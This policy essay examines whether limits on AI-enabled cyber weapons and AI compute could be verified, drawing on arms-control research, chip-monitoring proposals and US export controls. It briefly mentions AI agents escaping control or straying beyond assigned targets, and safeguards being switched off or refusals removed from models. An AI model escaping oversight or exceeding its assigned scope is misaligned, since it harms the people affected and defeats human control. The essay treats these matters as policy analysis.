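The decline could also make modest confidence-building measures more valuable. Launch notices have continued after the treaty's end and through years of war in Ukraine. Michael Elliott, who represented the US military in the New START talks, expects the ranges in intelligence estimates to widen without inspections, and a reliable notice is more useful to a government that knows less. But notices survive partly because they require so little of governments. The State Department could not have used them to determine whether Russia was above 1,550 warheads, so they cannot replace limits.

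I find the case for modest measures stronger, at least for the next few years. Russia appears to have stayed roughly within New START's caps after inspections stopped in 2020, and even after it stopped sending data in 2023. It helped that satellites would have revealed a large build-up and that neither Russia nor the United States could have carried one out quickly. Satellites cannot see AI agents, and an operator can copy them in minutes, so an unverified cap on them would have less to support it than New START had in its last years. A warning that an agent has escaped, such as the one the United States and China have agreed to arrange, does not depend on satellite detection or a slow build-up.

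## Whether limits on AI-enabled cyber weapons could be verified

New START's inspectors could count warheads because warheads are physical objects with a definite location. A cyber weapon is mostly code, usually built around an exploit, which is code that takes advantage of a software flaw. An operator can copy an exploit in a second, encrypt it so that it looks like random data, and store it on a memory card or a rented server abroad. Inspectors who watched a government delete its exploits could not know how many copies remained.

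AI makes limits on cyber weapons even harder to verify, because the same model can find software flaws for an attacker to exploit or for a company to repair. Inspectors who found such a model on a military computer would learn little about how its owner meant to use it.

### Revealing enough, but not too much

*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) argues that rivals seldom limit their weapons because inspections that would catch cheating can also expose other military information. In this account, a treaty's inspections must reveal enough that a cheat would probably get caught, but not so much that the inspecting side would do better to break the treaty and exploit what it had learned. If openness carried no such military risk, rivals could always reach a deal, however strong the temptation to cheat, because a state could remove the fear of cheating by letting inspectors look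 anywhere.

The following example uses invented numbers and reduces the second requirement to whether inspection harms a state more than the treaty benefits it. Suppose each side values a treaty at 20 points. A state that cheats gains 20 points if it succeeds and loses the treaty's 20 points if inspectors catch it. Cheating is then worthwhile unless the chance of detection is at least 50 per cent. Suppose also that this chance equals the share of relevant sites that inspectors search.

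Inspectors who searched all of a state's missile bases might learn enough about shelters and routines to set the state back 10 points in a war. Searching half the bases would set it back 5 points, which is less than the treaty is worth to it. If the state instead holds 60 secret exploits on its operators' computers, each worth one point, a search of half the computers would expose about 30 of them. An exploit works only until the target's owner repairs the flaw, so each exposed exploit would lose nearly all its value against the inspectors' country. The state would therefore lose about 30 points, more than the treaty is worth.

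| Invented example | Missiles | Exploits |
|---|---|---|
| Share of sites inspectors must search to deter cheating | 50% | 50% |
| Cost to the inspected state of searching that share | 5 points | 30 points |
| Largest share it can afford to open | 100% | 33% |
| Is a treaty possible? | Yes | No |

The result depends on the stakes. If both governments feared cyber conflict enough to value the treaty at 40 points, a one-in-three chance of detection would deter cheating, and the inspected state could accept opening two-thirds of its computers. AI could make verification easier or harder. A state whose models find new flaws every week loses less by showing an inspector the old ones. But it could also build a new stock soon after the inspectors left, and Coe and Vaynman find that the faster a state can arm, the closer monitoring has to be.

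Coe and Vaynman's historical cases support the general argument. Iraq suspended its banned weapons programmes by 1996 but obstructed the most intrusive inspections because it believed Washington would use them to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that would have shown France how poorly armed Britain was. The great powers did limit large warships, which spies could monitor without inspections. All these cases concern physical objects, so applying the argument to cyber weapons is a deduction, though Coe and Vaynman do say that warships should be easier to limit than cyber weapons of similar effect.

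Negotiators can sometimes find ways to verify compliance while revealing fewer secrets. In the talks on the INF Treaty, the United States first proposed inspections anywhere at any time, then concluded that it could not accept them on its own territory. It later devised a sensor for a Soviet missile factory that showed whether a departing missile was of a banned type without revealing the design of the others. In 2021 teams funded by DARPA, the US defence research agency, demonstrated a similar method for exploits, using mathematical proofs that someone has found a flaw without disclosing it. A state could use such proofs to show that it has a weapon, but they would not establish that it has no others, which a treaty would require.

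Neutral inspectors could see everything and report only whether a state had complied, but both sides would have to trust them. Coe and Vaynman note that the United States reportedly penetrated the UN inspection body in Iraq. An office with access to several countries' exploits would also be a target for intelligence services.

### Telling a weapon from a tool

The trade-off between detecting violations and protecting secrets is more severe for some technologies than others. In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) classified 24 military technologies by how easily an observer can tell military from civilian uses and by how widely armed forces and the economy use them. Inspectors need more access to detect a violation when the two uses look alike, and that access exposes more unrelated secrets when the technology is widely used.

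| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| Military use easy to recognise | Long-range missiles after 1970: limits agreed | Warships, tanks, aircraft: limits agreed, with restricted inspections or none |
| Military use hard to recognise | Nuclear technology: limits agreed, with intrusive inspections | Cyber weapons, drones, anti-satellite weapons: almost no limits agreed |

Vaynman and Volpe call the last group a "dead zone". The only treaty in it, the Biological Weapons Convention, has no means of verification. The superpowers' failed talks on anti-satellite weapons show how the problem arises. A spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also sabotage it, so Soviet negotiators wanted the American Space Shuttle on the list of banned weapons. The Americans refused but struggled to find a way for Moscow to check that the shuttle was harmless. By 1984 the Reagan administration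 was telling Congress that nobody could verify a complete ban and that inspections might reveal too much.

The parallel with cyber operations is close. Security companies break into their clients' networks to find weaknesses, using much the same tools and AI agents as an attacker. The difference is the client's permission, which leaves no trace in the code. Vaynman and Volpe expect military AI to fall into the dead zone too, because the signs of its purpose would lie deep inside systems that armed forces and companies also use for other work.

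The pattern is suggestive, but only five technologies fall into the dead zone, and verification may not be the only reason governments did not limit them. Lamberth and Scharre, in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*, find that arms control succeeds most often with weapons that are not especially valuable. Governments find cyber operations very useful for spying, so they might refuse to limit them even with a perfect inspection method. Military and civilian versions of a technology can also become easier to tell apart. In the 1960s the same Soviet rockets launched satellites and carried warheads, but missiles then moved into silos while space rockets stayed on open pads. No similar difference is emerging between the AI agents used by attackers and those used by security testers.

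### What a treaty could limit

A treaty could limit cyber weapons, the targets states attack, how they carry out attacks, or the AI models and computers they use.

| What the treaty limits | What inspectors or victims would check | How | What would escape |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possession of cyber weapons | Stocks of exploits and attack tools | Declarations and searches of military computers | Copies, flaws found later, tools held by contractors |
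| Targets | Whether an intruder entered a forbidden network | Each state searches its own networks | Intruders nobody finds, attacks blamed on the wrong state |
| Behaviour | Whether an operation spread, destroyed data or ignored a limit | Examination of captured code and records after an attack | Operations nobody finds, unused capabilities |
| AI models and compute | Chips, data centres and the work done on them | Chip counts, inspections, monitoring devices, interviews | Small computer clusters, models that already exist |

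A limit on possession would be the hardest to verify, for the reasons given in the invented example. Promises about targets require much less inspection, because the victim examines only its own systems. They also avoid the trade-off until a state has to prove a violation.

Vaynman and Volpe suggest that rules on behaviour may be more promising where limits on capabilities fail. Such a rule might forbid destructive code that spreads without control, or require attackers to confine damage to a chosen system. Victims can sometimes check whether an attacker complied by examining the code. Stuxnet, unlike NotPetya, had built-in limits of this kind. Researchers who examined it found that it caused damage only where it detected particular industrial equipment, and that it would stop spreading after 24 June 2012.

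AI agents make it harder to check compliance by examining the evidence left after an attack. Much of Stuxnet's behaviour was specified in the code it left on its victims' machines. An AI agent may instead run on a server abroad and send one command at a time, leaving the victim with a record of its actions but not its instructions. If the agent destroyed a hospital's data, that record could show that it broke a rule against destruction, but not whether its operators had ordered the destruction.

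A rule on behaviour also lets states respond to a violation only after the damage is done, and a state can break the rule by accident. Lamberth and Scharre cite 1940 as a warning. Germany and Britain were still refraining from bombing cities when German bombers strayed off course and hit central London. Britain bombed Berlin in return, and the restraint collapsed. An AI agent that left its assigned target could cause a cyber treaty to collapse in the same way. The parties would need to agree in advance on a procedure for accidents, such as immediate notice and help with repairs.

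Precise wording can also create loopholes. Before the First World War, governments banned projectiles that released poison gas, but in 1915 Germany released the gas from canisters instead. A government could similarly evade a ban on autonomous attacks by having an officer press a button to start each one.

### Checking chips and data centres

The remaining approach is to look for hardware rather than code. Developers train the most capable models on thousands of specialised chips, which are expensive and come from few factories. A treaty might cap the computing capacity, or compute, used to train a model, or require safety tests before a state puts a powerful model to wide use.

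Inspectors would first have to find the chips. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) write that inspectors could immediately start visiting declared data centres, counting the chips and installing cameras to check that none are removed. Scher and Thiergart prefer tracking chips from the factory to searching for secret data centres, because developers can increasingly spread one training run over several sites. A violator could therefore use many small clusters, and inspectors might have to monitor clusters of only a few thousand chips.

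A chip could also report its own location. A server at a known place sends it a message, the chip signs a reply with a secret key, and the server measures the delay. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply within 10 milliseconds shows that the chip is no more than 1,500 kilometres away. Inspectors would not have to enter the building. But anyone who extracted the secret key could use it to sign replies from another device.

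Inspectors then have to learn what the chips are doing. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides this into checking that a state's declared work follows the rules and checking that the state has no large-scale undeclared work. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a data centre's 10,000 chips supply 7.2 million chip-hours over 30 days. The operator submits records of jobs that used 7 million, and inspectors re-run randomly chosen pieces of those jobs in a separate data centre that both governments trust. If the results match, the records are probably accurate. The remaining 200,000 chip-hours would be too few for a forbidden training run that needed a million.

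The method would require two governments to build a data centre that neither could use to steal the other's models. AI chips do not always produce exactly the same numbers when they repeat a calculation, which complicates the comparison. A cheat might also design false jobs that pass the test. Baker and colleagues propose six largely independent layers of checks so that one can catch what another misses: security features inside the chips, taps on the cables between them, sensors that measure quantities such as power use, whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and ordinary intelligence work.

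A cruder method is to slow the connections between groups of chips. Chips training a model together must exchange enormous amounts of data, while a finished model answering questions needs to send only text. Scher and Thiergart describe groups of 128 chips with fast links inside each group and very slow links to the outside. Inspectors could then rule out efficient large-scale training without seeing any code.

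*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025), commissioned by the British government research agency ARIA, makes the most far-reaching proposal. It would place a second processor beside each AI chip, inside a case that disables the device if somebody tampers with it. This guarantee processor could confirm what the chip had done or block work that broke agreed rules. An international body would monitor the factories, keep a registry of chips and take apart about one in every thousand finished devices.

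Testing one device in a thousand works well against large-scale cheating. If a factory slipped 1,000 doctored devices into the supply, the test would have about a 63 per cent chance (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰) of catching at least one. A state would need many such devices to train a forbidden model, but Aarne and Petrie acknowledge that one might be enough to copy a finished model out of the system. The test would have only a one-in-a-thousand chance of catching a single doctored device.

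| Method | What it would show | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Visits, chip counts and cameras | Whether declared chips are where they should be | Usable now if states grant access |
| Whistleblowers and interviews | Possible violations of almost any rule | Usable now, effectiveness uncertain |
| Limits on connections | Whether chips could train a large model together | Probably needs only small changes to existing technology |
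| Signed location reports | Roughly where a chip is | Probably needs better protection against tampering |
| Cable taps, power sensors and re-run jobs | Whether declared work is genuine | Needs unbuilt devices, trusted data centres and further research |
| Guarantee processors | What a chip has done, with power to block it | One version could take under two years to design and test, Scher and Thiergart estimated in 2024 |

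Baker and colleagues conclude that states could eventually become confident in such checks, but that cheats will probably be able to evade the technical ones until research advances considerably. Their working paper has not been formally peer reviewed and draws partly on 18 expert interviews. Scher and Thiergart agree that most methods need years of research, but think physical access can often make up for missing technology. Relying on such access assumes political will that the two governments have not shown. It also raises Coe and Vaynman's trade-off again, because data centres hold commercial and military secrets too.

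### Why limits on large training runs would miss cyber operations

These proposals deal with computing on the scale needed to train the strongest models, but using a finished model to break into a network does not require that much. Baker and colleagues restrict their study to the use of thousands of chips for several months, partly so that inspectors leave smaller users alone.

In the UK AI Security Institute's hardest simulated network, GPT-6.2 Astra's median successful run cost $168. At an assumed rental price of $2.50 per chip-hour, that is about 67 chip-hours. The 200,000 unexplained chip-hours in the example above would be too few for a forbidden training run but enough for nearly 3,000 such intrusions. This estimate is rough, because OpenAI's price covers more than the chips and a large model needs many chips at once to run. Even if each intrusion needed ten times as many chip-hours,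 200,000 would be enough for about 300.

Slower connections would not help either, because they are designed to leave chips able to run finished models, which is the capability that matters for an AI agent that breaks into networks.

A cap on training also comes too late for models that already exist. Once a developer publishes an open-weight model, every intelligence service can keep a copy, and no later agreement can recall those copies. An agency can also train its copy further on examples of successful attacks, which takes far less compute than building a model from scratch. Aarne and Petrie accept that small amounts of unregistered compute would stay outside their system, but they expect the system to govern the most powerful models, which they consider the main danger.

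Limiting the compute used to train AI models would have some value for cyber operations. If both countries delayed the next generation of models, defenders would have more time to repair flaws that current models can find. The capabilities of today's strongest closed model would still become common, but attackers would not gain a stronger model every few months. The limit would slow the growth of the threat but would not reduce the number of attacks that states can already carry out.

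Rules on the models' behaviour would be more specific. Scher and Thiergart suggest that developers could build models to refuse work that violates international agreements, and they think this is probably feasible for current systems after a few years of research. A rival could use a sealed area of a chip to test a model without seeing its inner workings, and to confirm that the company had released the same version. This could work for commercial products, but it would not stop a military from running another version with the refusals removed, just as the British testers switched off the safeguards for their experiment.

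Human sources might be the best hope of detecting a secret programme, because they can report what an agency does with a few machines. But Baker and colleagues note that whistleblowing depends on how many people know the secret and how loyal they are. With AI, an operation needs fewer people, so there would be fewer potential witnesses.

### Export controls on software and chips

Governments can also restrict what a rival obtains, which doesn't require the rival's consent or inspections on its territory. The Wassenaar Arrangement coordinates export controls on arms and dual-use goods among 42 countries, including Russia but not China. In 2013 its members added controls on systems that create, deliver or control "intrusion software", broadly code that evades security measures to take data or run commands. They were mainly concerned about companies selling spyware to repressive governments.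 Each member decides for itself which exports to license.

The wording also nearly obstructed defenders. When the US Commerce Department proposed its own version in 2015, researchers objected that they might need a licence to discuss a flaw with a colleague abroad. In 2017 the members exempted disclosing flaws and responding to incidents, and American rules followed in 2022. The controls can affect a company, as when Italy withdrew the spyware maker Hacking Team's general export licence in 2016. But they do not cover freely published software such as ARTEX, and they regulate only exports, not what a government builds for its own use.

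Chip controls have a better physical basis, and the United States has used them against China since October 2022, though its policy has not been steady. *Perkins Coie's BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework (2025)* describes a rule that the outgoing Biden administration issued in January 2025. It required licences worldwide for advanced chips and for the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, roughly what 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips can do in nine or ten months. The Trump administration never enforced the rule.

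In January 2026 the Commerce Department relaxed its export policy on some chips for China. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of refusal with case-by-case review of licence applications. The conditions in the Federal Register cap total shipments of a product to China and Macau at half of what the maker ships to American users, and require buyers to screen out unauthorised remote users.

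Remote use of chips had become a large gap in US export controls. A Chinese-owned company outside China has needed a licence to receive advanced chips since November 2023, as Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* (2026) explains, but it could rent time on chips owned by others. Singh's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips* cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, a US think tank, that rented foreign capacity could supply a quarter of China's AI compute by the end of 2026.

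The US government moved to close this gap on 16 November 2026. According to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), exporters now need a licence to supply any data centre, or group of linked ones, that will give companies from China and other countries under US arms embargoes more computing power than about 750 H100 chips provide. Chips for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil also need licences, with an exception for American companies that meet reporting requirements. The rule also formally repealed the January 2025 rule.

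The November rule is meant to hinder the use of American chips "to train advanced SI models" (Johnson 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*). A Chinese company can still rent 750 chips without triggering the rule, which could carry out about 270 intrusions a day at the rough figure used above of 67 chip-hours per intrusion. Chinese hackers can also use chips already in China, including Chinese-made ones. The controls may delay stronger Chinese models, but they do little to limit attacks with existing ones.

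Even the delay from export controls is uncertain. Singh reports a claim by Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, that four Chinese companies built their latest models on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which the United States bars from export to China. The claim comes from a social media post, so it needs confirmation. Unlike a treaty partner, a country under export controls has not promised to comply, so its rival has no agreed procedure for complaining about smuggling.

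### Restricted access to the strongest models

A developer can withhold its best model from general release, as Anthropic did with Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. This can give selected defenders time to find and repair flaws before attackers have a comparable tool. It works only while nobody else catches up and the weights stay secret, and a spy would need to copy them only once. Competitors can also train their own models on a stronger model's answers, as US agencies have accused Chinese companies of doing.

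The lag between closed and open-weight models suggests that restricting a model gives defenders with access a lead of months rather than years. Restriction also disadvantages defenders without access, most of them probably in smaller or poorer countries. Beijing cannot verify that a restricted American model is used only for defence. If US agencies have access to it, Chinese officials may see it as a weapon that Washington is keeping for itself.

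### China's objection and a possible exchange

China argues that the United States uses national security as a pretext for export controls meant to hold China back. After the United States restricted chip exports in October 2022, China's foreign ministry accused it of trying to preserve its technological hegemony, and in December China took the dispute to the World Trade Organization. China's Global AI Governance Initiative of 2023 opposes using technological monopolies and coercive measures to obstruct other countries' AI development.

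The November rule supports part of this complaint. It applies to companies based on where they are headquartered, whether or not they work for the military, and its stated aim is to impede the training of advanced models in general. It exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those of online shops, so it does not ban all Chinese AI. Washington can answer that the same chips can train a medical model or one that finds flaws in power stations, and that outsiders cannot tell which it will be. But if so, any control strong enough to slow Chinese military AI will also slow civilian AI, and Beijing's charge can hold even if Washington is acting in good faith.

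Washington has already used such controls as bargaining chips. As part of a trade truce with Beijing, it suspended a set of export rules, issued in September 2025, that had extended American trade restrictions to companies at least half owned by blacklisted ones. The suspension was for one year from 10 November 2025 (Federal Register, 2025). By contrast, EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026) reports that the chip rule of November 2026 took effect on the day Trump met Xi in Shenzhen.

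Baker and colleagues suggest that if the United States could verify how buyers used its chips, it could replace some country-wide bans with narrower conditions. China would get more chips, and in exchange the United States would learn more about the largest training runs.

Beijing would have to trust the monitoring devices. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged back doors in a chip made for the Chinese market. Nvidia denied installing any. Aarne and Petrie suggest that each side could build its own guarantee processor, and that a device would lock unless both processors agreed. Neither government would then have to trust the other's hardware, but both would still have to trust the case around it. This would help limit cyber operations only indirectly, because an intelligence service could keep running an existing model on a few unregistered chips.
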